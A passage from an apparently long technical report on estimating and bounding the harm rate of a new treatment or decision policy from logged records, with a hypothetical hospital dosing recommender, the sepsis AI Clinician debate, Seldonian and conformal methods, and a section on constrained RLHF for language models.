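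That guarantee is useful, but it concerns only the average error. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the correction still depends on the number of records with substantial weight. In the ten-step example, the correction comes from the same ten patients. If each whole episode is treated as one decision, the model predicts a 1% bleeding rate for everyone, and one of the ten patients bled, then the correction (with weights that add up to one) is 10% − 1% = 9%. The estimate is 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as it would be without the model.

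### Why rare harm is harder to estimate than reward

The relative error of an estimated rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of events in the usable records. The table compares three invented outcomes for the ten-step recommender and for a more modest one that fixes the dose at only one step and copies the doctors' random choices at the other nine. Half of the 10,000 records match the modest recommender.

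| Outcome | Rate | Expected events in 10 usable records | Expected events in 5,000 usable records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test in the target range | 50% | 5 | 2,500 |
| Major bleed | 2% | 0.2 | 100 |
| Fatal bleed | 0.1% | 0.01 | 5 |

For the modest recommender, the hospital could estimate the first rate to within about 2% of its value, the rate of major bleeds to within about 10%, and the rate of fatal bleeds to within about 45%. So the hospital may be able to use the same records to show that a policy earns more reward, but learn very little from them about whether it meets a limit on deaths.

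Fitted models also handle rare events poorly. A model that predicts no bleeds is right for 98% of patients, so standard training penalises it little. Even a good model cannot predict which patient will bleed. When one does, the model's error is close to 1, and the doubly robust estimate includes that error multiplied by its weight.

When there are few records, importance sampling usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. Underestimating reward makes a new policy look worse than it is, so the hospital may miss an improvement, while underestimating cost makes the policy look safer than it is.

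### What the methods assume

All these methods need coverage. In its strict form, the assumption is that the baseline policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take:

if π(a|s) > 0, then π₀(a|s) > 0.

This condition is weak, since the coin-tossing doctors satisfy it with only ten usable records. Thomas proves that when it fails, plain importance sampling gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the truth. Such an estimate is cautious when it measures reward but dangerous when it measures harm. Suppose the recommender would give 5% of patients a dose that no doctor has ever tried, and 20% of those patients would bleed. They would add one percentage point to the true bleeding rate, which is the hospital's entire limit, but nothing to the estimate.

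A fitted model can produce a number for the untried dose only by extrapolating. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a criticism from 2019 that learning algorithms may favour dangerous treatments for very ill patients, because the usual treatments have poor results in these patients while rare ones have high but noisy estimates. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their own learned policies, which tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment because doctors had almost never done so and the records contained few bad results from it.

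Importance sampling also requires the baseline policy's action probabilities. Software can log them, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose a particular dose. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* makes this objection to most unbiased methods in intensive care. Analysts usually estimate the probabilities with a second model. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does this and mixes in 5% random choice, which keeps the estimated probabilities away from zero and the weights from becoming extremely large. However, small errors in the estimates multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.50 at each of ten steps and the estimate is 0.55, each weight is 39% of its correct value. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels an error that is the same in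 every record, but not one that differs between patients.

A third assumption is that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose half the patients are frail, and the records don't show which. A high dose doubles the risk of bleeding for everyone, and the doctors mostly avoid giving it to the frail:

| | Bleeding rate on low dose | Bleeding rate on high dose | Share given high dose |
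|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 0.5% | 1% | 90% |
| Frail patients | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| All patients, as recorded | 2.75% | 1.5% | 50% |

In the records, the high dose appears to cut bleeding by almost half. Importance sampling would predict a bleeding rate of 1.5% for a recommender that gave everyone the high dose, but the true rate would be 3.5%. A model fitted to the same records would make the same mistake, so a doubly robust estimate would fail too. Extra records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records include every such factor. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether they do.

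Finally, conditions have to stay as they were when the records were made. Wang and colleagues' example is a medicine first tested on young, healthy people and then given to the elderly. One response is to calculate how bad the result could be if conditions changed by a stated amount. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does this for a policy in a sepsis simulator, letting the probabilities of what happens next differ from the logged ones by up to a chosen factor. A method that combines a model with weights gave median worst-case values of 0.532 with no change, 0.515 with a factor of 2 and 0.338 with a factor of 4. A method that used only weights gave 0.386, 0.534 and 0.287. A worst case can't improve as the range of possibilities widens, so the rise from 0.386 to 0.534 must be estimation error. The engineer also has to choose the factor,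 and can't determine from the old records how much future conditions will differ.

### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can check an estimator in a simulated task by running the new policy and comparing its actual score with the estimate. Thomas did this in a small grid world, where an agent moves one square at a time for up to 100 steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the old policy, which moved at random, scored 0.836, and the new one scored 0.900. From 500,000 episodes of random movement, plain importance sampling estimated the new policy's score correctly to three decimal places.

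That success was fragile. About 70% of the episodes contributed almost nothing to the estimate, and one contributed 68, although no real score can exceed 1. In principle, a single episode could have contributed about 10⁶⁰. With the per-decision method, every episode contributed between about 0.8 and 1.6, so far fewer records would have given a good answer. Both methods are unbiased and differ only in spread. Researchers therefore usually compare estimators by mean squared error, which includes both bias and spread.

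Thomas also tested a policy for online advertising, using 100,000 records. Under the old policy, 0.432% of opportunities led to a click. A weighted per-decision method predicted 0.484% for the new policy, against a reference value of 0.496%. The predicted click rate was very close, with an error of about 2%, but it missed nearly a fifth of the increase over the old policy. If the clicks had been injuries and the limit had been 0.49%, someone relying on the estimate would have approved a policy that broke the limit.

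These conditions were favourable. Thomas's old policies were computer programs with known probabilities, so their decisions didn't depend on information missing from the records, as a doctor's might.

### The dispute over sepsis treatment

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) applied these methods to real patients' records. Its system, the AI Clinician, recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. The researchers developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale where death counts as −100 and survival as +100, weighted importance sampling gave a median value of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI Clinician.

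If we ignore the discount on later rewards, this implies that mortality would fall from about 22% to about 8%. According to the same paper, all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed. Such a large gain from adjusting two existing treatments was therefore surprising. As further evidence, the paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

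Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who also worked on the AI Clinician, had already given reasons to doubt both kinds of evidence. They learned a similar policy from 19,275 patients in one of the same databases and tried several estimators on it. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

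The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from a patient in serious danger, so the records that match "never treat" come from people who were not very ill, most of whom survived. A doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but its model biased the estimate upward. The apparent advantage disappeared with an estimator that used no model.

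Matching doses provided no stronger evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses and got the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got much the same shape when the recommendations were random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to agree with how doctors treated the patients who survived.

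In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, observing that a zero-drug policy outscored the doctors in most of their repetitions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. They had also restricted the system to fairly common treatments. In 513 of its 750 patient states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action.

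The reply is right that the AI Clinician is very different from a policy of no treatment. But it concedes that the estimator can give a policy a high score because of the kind of patient whose records match it. The 5% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because importance sampling needs whole sequences of choices to match. If 5% of doctors make the recommended choice at each of five steps, and the choices are independent, about one patient in 3 million receives the full sequence.

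The same reply reports that when the fitted model simulated the doctors' own policy, it predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with an actual 22.5%. This is a good check of the model where data are plentiful, but little evidence about treatments that doctors seldom gave. Komorowski and colleagues called the system "nowhere near ready as a medical device", and their original paper had said that it would need prospective clinical trials.

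Later work has not resolved the problem. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations of ten policies on sepsis records, varying the evaluation metric, the reward and the group of patients. The ranking of the algorithms changed with the metric and the reward, and in some cases random treatment beat the learned policies. It is hard to believe that random doses are really better, so some of the estimates must be misleading. Luo and colleagues recommend always including naive policies, such as random treatment, as a check on the evaluation. Reporting several estimators, as the 2026 paper on medical notes does with four, can reveal disagreements, but estimators that agree may still share an error that comes from the records.

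Larger studies of narrower questions face the same objection. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. Using records of more than 14,000 patients, the study projected that following its learned policy would reduce the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The guide explains the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor must be to account for a result. For an odds ratio of 0.81 and a fairly common outcome, the E-value is about 1.46. This means an unrecorded factor associated with both the treatment and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 could explain the whole benefit. How ill a patient looks to an experienced doctor could plausibly be such a factor.

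Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a standard check for this kind of bias to the treatment studies. The check tests whether, after weighting, patients who received different treatments are alike in age, blood pressure and other recorded features. Spear and colleagues concluded that either the studies have a high risk of bias or the check is inadequate for long sequences of decisions. In either case, they argue, nobody can call the results statistically robust.

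### Collecting better records

Many of these problems come from how the hospital gathered its records, and it can gather future ones differently. Gottesman and colleagues recommend working with practitioners to record whatever guides their decisions, and evaluating policies that stay close to current practice. They also suggest that a system offer several acceptable treatments instead of only one, because more of the records then get some weight in the evaluation.

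The hospital could go further and let software choose at random between doses that its doctors consider equally acceptable. The software would log the exact probabilities, and a random choice can't depend on a patient's unrecorded frailty. If it chose between two doses with equal probability at each of ten steps, only about ten records in 10,000 would match the recommender's doses throughout and be usable. If it instead chose the recommender's dose 90% of the time, about 3,500 records would match at all ten steps, and at a bleed rate of 2% they would include about 70 bleeds. But those patients would in effect be taking part in a live trial of the recommender, and would bear any risk it carries.

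Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, design the data-collecting policy mathematically. Out of all collecting policies μ that give an unbiased estimate, they look for the one with the least random error, subject to

E[C under μ] ≤ (1 + ε) × E[C under π].

With ε = 0, the cost of collecting the data must not exceed the cost of running the new policy π. The method works backwards from the last step and learns from old logged data. In grid worlds, its average cost per episode was about 15% lower than the new policy's, while that of a method designed only to reduce random error was about 60% higher. On five simulated robot tasks, Chen and colleagues matched the accuracy of direct testing with 25.4% to 57.5% less total cost.

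The constraint is relative to the recommender, so if the recommender would cause bleeds in 5% of patients, the collecting policy is allowed to do the same. The method also relies on estimating harm from the old records, which may have poor coverage.

The savings would be harder to achieve if the hospital were measuring harm instead of reward. Suppose the new policy mixes two doses, one of which causes four times as many bleeds as the other. To estimate the bleeding rate most precisely, the hospital would have to double the new policy's ratio of riskier to safer doses. The constraint forbids this when ε = 0, and the best permitted choice is to run the new policy unchanged. Chen and colleagues recommend the same choice when there are too few old records to design a collecting policy.

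## How does an uncertain estimate become a deployment decision?

Suppose the hospital's records put the recommender's bleeding rate at 0.5%, well under its limit of 1%. The true rate could still be 2%. To allow for this, the hospital can compute a confidence bound U, a value that the true cost exceeds with probability at most δ, and follow the rule

deploy only if U ≤ d.

If a policy with a true cost above d passes, then U ≤ d < true cost, so the true cost is above the bound U. By the definition of the bound, this happens with probability at most δ. With δ = 5%, a policy that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

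Even if each unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of passing, more than 5% of the policies that pass can be unsafe. Suppose hospitals test 1,000 policies, of which 900 break the limit. Up to about 45 of those 900 would pass. If 45 do, and half of the 100 safe policies also pass, 45 of the 95 deployed policies break the limit.

### How large weights widen the bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. If n independent costs all lie between 0 and b, then

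U = average cost + b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance V of the observed costs:

U = average cost + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

It is usually better for rare harm. The variance is then small, and the range b is divided by roughly n instead of √n.

When the hospital works from old records, it multiplies each cost by an importance weight, so b becomes the largest possible weight. The table shows how this changes the bounds at δ = 5%. All three rows use 10,000 patients and a recommender that truly causes bleeds in 0.5% of them. The second row shows the modest recommender, which fixes the dose at one step and copies the doctors at the other nine. The third row shows a recommender that fixes the dose at all ten steps.

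| Evidence | Largest weight | Estimated rate | Hoeffding bound | Empirical Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trial, 50 bleeds | 1 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Old records, 25 bleeds among 5,000 that match | 2 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Old records, no bleeds among 10 that match | 1,024 | 0% | 1,253% | 88% |

The hospital would deploy in the first two cases if it used the empirical Bernstein bound, but in none if it used Hoeffding's. No results could have led it to deploy under Hoeffding's bound, because even a direct trial of 10,000 patients with no bleeds gives a bound of 1.2%.

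In the third case, the hospital has the lowest estimate and the worst bound. To get an empirical Bernstein bound of 1% with weights up to 1,024, it would need about 880,000 records, with no bleeds among those that matched. A better formula would not bring the bound down to 1% with the 10,000 records it has. If the hospital treats the ten matching patients as a small trial, the bound is still 26%.

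An engineer can check for this problem before computing any bound. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, discuss the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is roughly the number of direct observations that the weighted records are worth. It is 5,000 for the modest recommender and 10 for the other. Kuzborskij and colleagues derive a tighter bound for single decisions by dividing by the sum of the weights, but they also point out that the most interesting new policies tend to be the ones with the most extreme weights.

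### Capping the largest values

The largest possible weight is often far greater than any weight in the records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, use this to get a better lower bound on reward. They replace every weighted reward X by Y = min(X, c), where c is a cap. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the average of Y is also one on the average of X:

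true reward ≥ average of Y − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is now the variance of Y. The cap c has replaced the range b. If c is too high, the last term is large, and if it is too low, the average of Y loses too much. The cap must not depend on the records used for the bound, so they choose it with a twentieth of the data and compute the bound with the rest.

One experiment compared four methods of computing a 95% lower bound on a policy's reward, using 100,000 episodes from a different policy. The task was the mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, and reward was on a scale from 0 to 1. The average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest was about 316, although the largest possible was more than a billion.

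| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

All four statements are correct, but the last two are useless because a reward can't be below zero. At this sample size, Hoeffding's formula multiplies the range by about 0.0039 and the empirical Bernstein formula by about 0.000086, which accounts for the 45-fold difference between them. Neither factor is small enough to offset a range of over a billion. With a cap of 100, which is close to the best value here, the last term of the capped bound is only about 0.009.

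Anderson's method doesn't use the range. In effect, it sets the largest 0.43% of the observed values to zero and averages the rest. The drop from 0.191 to 0.055 therefore means about 430 of the 100,000 episodes accounted for about 70% of the average. The method also requires all the records to come from a single policy.

Even the capped bound needs a lot of data when the outcome is rare. Thomas and colleagues also tested an advertising policy in a simulator fitted to a large company's website. The old policy produced 0.0765 clicks per sequence of 20 adverts and the new one 0.086, or 12% more. After 2 million sequences, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, barely above the old policy's figure. After 5 million, it was 0.0803. Collecting that many sequences is feasible for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day but not for a hospital.

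### Turning a bound on reward into a bound on harm

The hospital can count each patient without a bleed as a reward of 1, compute a lower bound L on the share of such patients, and use 1 − L as the upper bound on the bleeding rate. It can't apply the cap directly to bleeds, because capping lowers the average and the result could be well below the true rate.

This also helps where coverage fails. Weighted costs leave out patients who would get an untried dose, but the reversed calculation gives them no reward, which amounts to assuming that they all bleed. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds in such cases.

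The reversed calculation is less precise. For the modest recommender, it gives a bound of 3.4% even without a cap, compared with 0.9% for the direct empirical Bernstein bound. Most patients don't bleed, so the reversed average depends heavily on how many records happen to match, which adds far more noise than the few bleeds do. For the ten-step recommender, the lower bound on patients without bleeds is below zero at any cap. So the hospital has to choose between a fairly tight bound that relies on coverage and a loose one that doesn't.

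### Approximate bounds

Many practitioners use looser methods that need much less data. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed and gives

U = average cost + t × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation and t is about 1.64 for a large sample at δ = 5%. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the existing records, with repetition, and looks at how much the average varies.

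*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calls methods based on the t-test and the bootstrap "semi-safe", because they rest on an assumption that is false but often reasonable. In 100,000 trials of 95% lower bounds on data with a long upper tail, similar to weighted rewards, the strict bound was never wrong. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test's error rate rose towards 5% as the sample grew. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) combines the bootstrap with a model learned from the records, which needs even less data but adds the model's own errors.

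These results are for lower bounds on reward, and they don't carry over to rare harm. Four times in five, the ten-step recommender's estimated bleeding rate was zero, although the true rate was 2%. Whenever that happens, the standard deviation is also zero, and the t-test gives an upper bound of exactly 0%. The bootstrap gives the same bound because every resample contains only zeros. The hospital would approve the recommender each time, despite a nominal δ of 5%.

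### Choosing a policy without spoiling the test

So far the hospital has had one fixed recommender to test, but in practice it will search through many for the best. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues explain in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that picking the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. If the hospital tests two unsafe policies on the same records and accepts either one that passes, its chance of a mistake can be as high as 2δ, and a real search covers thousands of policies.

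Seldonian algorithms deal with this by separating the search from the test. The name covers any learning algorithm that satisfies

P( true cost of the returned policy ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with the freedom to return no policy at all. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the records at random into a search set and a test set.
2. Use the search set to find the most rewarding policy that is likely to pass the test.
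3. Compute the upper confidence bound for that one policy on the test set.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at most d. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The test records were not used to choose the policy, so the ordinary bound applies no matter how extensive the search was. The version by Thomas and colleagues uses a fifth of the records for the search and the rest for the test.

Splitting the records leaves fewer for the test, which raises the bound. With all 10,000 records, the modest recommender's bound was 0.94%. If the hospital keeps 8,000 for the test and again observes a rate of 0.5%, the bound is 1.02% and the recommender fails. To pass, it can have at most 19 bleeds among the roughly 4,000 matching test records, an observed rate of 0.475%. The search therefore has to use a limit stricter than 1%. Aiming for 1% would produce a policy that almost certainly fails, and even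 a policy with a true rate of 0.475% would pass only about half the time.

A policy is more likely to look excellent by luck when the search set is small. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the new policy with the old one. If the doctors choose an action 40% of the time and the mixture is half and half, the mixed policy must choose it between 20% and 70% of the time. They decide how much of the new policy to include by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one part of the search set and checking on another.

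On the mountain car, with δ = 5% and the old policy's performance as the standard to beat, the strict version never changed the policy with 50 episodes. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. The bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50. No version had more than 0.6% of its approvals turn out to be mistakes, far below the permitted 5%.

The method in *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens to the guarantee if the last test is missing. The paper studies routes on which a bus may detour to pick up passengers. The method creates many small variations of the present policy, computes the capped 2015 bound for each, and trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. It then adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted bound, with δ = 10%. The paper calls the result a "deploy-or-not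 certificate".

In simulation, average ridership in the worst 5% of cases rose from 57.1 to 63.5 passengers an hour. The repeated version of the 2015 procedure, starting from the same policy, reached only 57.5. Kang and colleagues describe no final test on held-out records. The 90% confidence applies to a policy fixed in advance, but they chose theirs for having the highest predicted bound, and the network's predictions may also be wrong. Their method looks like a good way to do step 2, but it would need steps 3 and 4 before the certificate was valid. Their Chicago case study was also run in a traffic simulator.

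### High-confidence training of language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. Chittepu and colleagues train two preference models, a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmfulness.

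During training they require

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ d,

where K depends on δ and on the sizes of the training batch and the test set. They deliberately make K larger than the final test needs. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound. No importance weights are necessary, because the new model can answer the prompts itself without anyone being exposed to the answers.

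With δ = 10%, all 30 trials on a small model produced a policy that passed the test, and none of those policies broke the limit on a larger set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes out of 30 would happen about 4% of the time. The result supports the guarantee but can't show that the failure rate is much below 10%.

They also compared the new method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same cost constraint but no safety margin, at five limits from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits and broke those at −9 and −12. The new method met all five, though with only one trial of each. The extra caution didn't make the answers less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

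The guarantee applies to the learned cost model's scores, not to harm itself. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of dangerous answer, a language model that produces such answers can pass with high confidence. As with costs learned from safety labels, the data also don't determine where the limit lies, and adding 5 to every score could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF used extra training terms to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. They acknowledge that the guarantee also assumes users' prompts stay the same, and that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

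### Several guardrails at once

A hospital may want separate limits on bleeds, strokes and readmissions. If it tests one fixed policy and deploys it only if the policy meets every limit with confidence, the chance of a wrong approval stays at δ, because a policy that breaks any limit still has to pass the test for that limit. The extra tests make it harder for good policies to pass. A policy with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five.

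Choosing among many policies is the larger difficulty. The standard Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of combinations of policy and limit. With 2,949 policies and two limits, δ = 10% becomes 0.0017% for each combination. Choosing a policy on one half of the data and testing it on the other avoids this correction, but when the effects are small compared with the noise, a policy that looks good in the first half often fails in the second.

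Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid both by adding random noise to the selection. Their algorithm estimates each policy's lowest safety margin, adds noise to it, and keeps a small number of policies whose noisy margin is high enough. The noise ensures that changing any one record barely alters the chance of keeping a given policy:

P(selection from records D) ≤ e^ε × P(selection from records D′),

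where D and D′ differ in one record. A selection that depends so little on the individual records can't exploit their quirks much, so the algorithm may use all the records again for the final test. With the settings in the paper, it has to compute its bounds at an error level of about 8% instead of 10%, and correct only for the few policies that it kept. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

Cho and colleagues tested their method on data from a technology company's experiment with text messages. A new policy had to improve user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records, their method found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting and the Bonferroni correction, and none of its choices broke a limit. On artificial data with clearer effects and 2,500 policies, the Bonferroni correction found an acceptable policy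 in 54% of runs and their method in only 20%, because their method adds noise, which wastes information when the data are already informative.

The experiment also illustrates the earlier warning about δ. With 500 or fewer records and approximate bounds, up to 44% of the policies returned by one version of data splitting broke a limit, compared with a nominal 10%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to using large-sample approximations on small samples. Their error rate also counts only the policies returned, and δ doesn't limit that rate even when the bounds are exact.

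### Conformal risk control

Sometimes a system has a single setting that makes it more or less cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for choosing it. Suppose the hospital has a warning system that flags patients who are likely to bleed, without changing anyone's dose. A higher setting λ flags more patients. The cost is 1 if a patient bleeds without a warning and 0 otherwise. The rule is to use the lowest λ for which

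( C₁(λ) + … + Cₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ d,

where Cᵢ(λ) is the cost for past patient i at that setting and B is the largest possible cost. With 10,000 records, B = 1 and d = 1%, the hospital may miss at most 99 of its 200 bleeds.

The proof starts from the case in which the hospital already knows the next patient's cost and can choose the lowest λ at which the average cost over all n + 1 patients is at most d. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the expected cost is at most d. In practice the hospital doesn't know the next patient's cost, so it uses the maximum possible cost, B. This can't lower λ, and a higher λ never raises the cost, so the expected cost is still at most d.

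The rule contains no δ. It limits the average loss over all the sets of records the hospital might have collected, and for a particular set the chosen λ may well be too low. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to finding polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp area missed, the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so probably more than 40% of the splits came out above 10%. An empirical Bernstein bound with δ = 5%, for a setting fixed in advance, would allow 68 missed bleeds instead of 99. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for years may prefer the stricter limit.

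The rule also fails if more caution can increase the loss. A lower dose of blood thinner causes fewer bleeds but more clots, so a loss that counts both may fall and then rise as the dose is reduced. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the violation can then be almost as large as B. They replace each patient's loss at λ with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one, which is safe but often much too strict. For losses that can rise with caution, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees when there are many records compared with settings, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives them when removing one record hardly changes the chosen setting. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tightens the original method but still assumes that the most cautious setting always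 meets the limit.

Prinster and colleagues extend the idea from warnings to actions. They start with a policy known to be safe and a bolder new one, and cap how much more likely the new policy may make any action:

new probability / safe probability ≤ β.

With β near zero, the system behaves almost exactly like the safe policy, and with a large β it follows the new one. The method starts with β near zero and raises it as long as the risk estimated from the reweighted records, with an allowance for the worst case, stays within the limit. Because β also caps the importance weights, the method avoids the policies for which the records provide the least evidence. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee again holds on average, and it requires conditions to stay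 the same and at least one policy to be safe already.

### Choosing δ and testing again

The papers above set δ at 5% or 10%, which are conventions rather than judgements about harm. Reducing δ loosens the bounds only slowly, because δ enters them through a logarithm. Going from 5% to 0.1% makes Hoeffding's margin about 50% wider and roughly doubles the range term in the empirical Bernstein bound. If wrongly approving a policy could kill people, a δ of 0.1% may be well worth the additional records.

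δ is a worst case. A policy just over the limit is the most likely to pass by mistake, and one far over it is much less likely to. This offers some reassurance if the bound is strict, but not if it comes from the t-test on ten matching records.

Repeated testing undermines δ more quickly. Thomas and colleagues also designed a version of their procedure that keeps proposing policies as data arrive. Their paper first stated that the chance of at least one bad approval in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to

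P(at least one bad approval in k rounds) ≤ min(1, kδ).

If a hospital tests a new policy every month, and each test has at most a 5% chance (δ) of wrongly approving a policy, the chance of at least one wrong approval in a year is at most 12 × 5% = 60%. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, but Thomas notes that nobody has shown that this lower limit holds when the rounds share search data.

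The hospital can plan for 12 tests by using δ/12 in each, which makes Hoeffding's margin about 35% wider. If it doesn't know how many tests there will be, it can use half of δ for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Tests repeated during a release need a similar adjustment.

Reusing the test records is a separate problem, because once the hospital has seen a policy fail on them, its next policy may depend on what it learned. An engineer who gets "no solution found", changes a training setting and tries again on the same records is also running a second test, even if nobody counts it. Thomas and colleagues knowingly reuse test records in the version of their procedure they recommend. They expect the strict bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error this introduces, which was true in their experiments but is not guaranteed.

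### When nothing passes

An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the Seldonian guarantee for every δ, so evaluators also have to consider how often good policies pass.

In the hospital's test on 8,000 records, the modest recommender could have at most 19 bleeds and still pass. A policy with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about once in 6,000 tests, although the hospital was willing to accept one in 20. The test is also strict enough that a policy with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 47% of the time. Because all the usable records have the same weight here, the hospital could instead use an exact test for counts. That test allows 29 bleeds, keeps the chance of a wrong approval below 5%, and passes the 0.5% policy 98% of the time. There is no such simple alternative when the weights are unequal.

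Rejecting a good policy also does harm. Chittepu and colleagues, like others who use Seldonian methods, count "no solution found" as safe by definition, since the practitioner can go back to an existing system. But the hospital would go back to relying on its doctors, and 2% of their patients bleed, which is twice the limit. Each time the test rejects a recommender with a true rate of 0.5%, the hospital keeps a practice that causes 150 more bleeds per 10,000 patients.

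A policy closer to the doctors' practice is easier to test but may not be safe enough to pass. If the ten-step recommender followed its own choice half the time and the doctors' coin toss otherwise, its largest weight would fall from 1,024 to about 58, but the empirical Bernstein bound would still be at least 5%, even with no bleeds. If it followed its own choice a fifth of the time, the largest weight would be about 6 and the minimum bound about 0.5%, low enough for a limit of 1%. But that policy is mostly the doctors' practice, so its bleeding rate is probably near 2%, above the limit. The hospital can therefore use its records to test only policies similar to one that already breaks the limit, and those are unlikely to pass unless a small change in dosing prevents most of the bleeds.

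Before it trains anything, the hospital can check whether a policy could pass by computing the bound as if the test records contained no harm. If the result is above the limit d, no policy with those weights can pass, and the hospital needs a different policy, a different limit or new data.

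## How much trial operation does a very small limit require?

If old records can't show that a recommender meets its limit, the hospital can try the recommender on new patients and count the bleeds. This doesn't require importance weights or a model of the patients, but it can require a great many patients, and the number grows as the limit shrinks.

### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the recommender's true violation rate, and assume that one patient's outcome has no bearing on another's. The chance that n patients in a row have no bleed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants this chance to be at most 5% whenever p is above the limit d. The chance is highest when p is only just above d, so the hospital needs

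(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − d) is about −d when d is small, n is roughly 3/d.

To allow for one bleed, the hospital needs the chance of at most one to be 5% or less:

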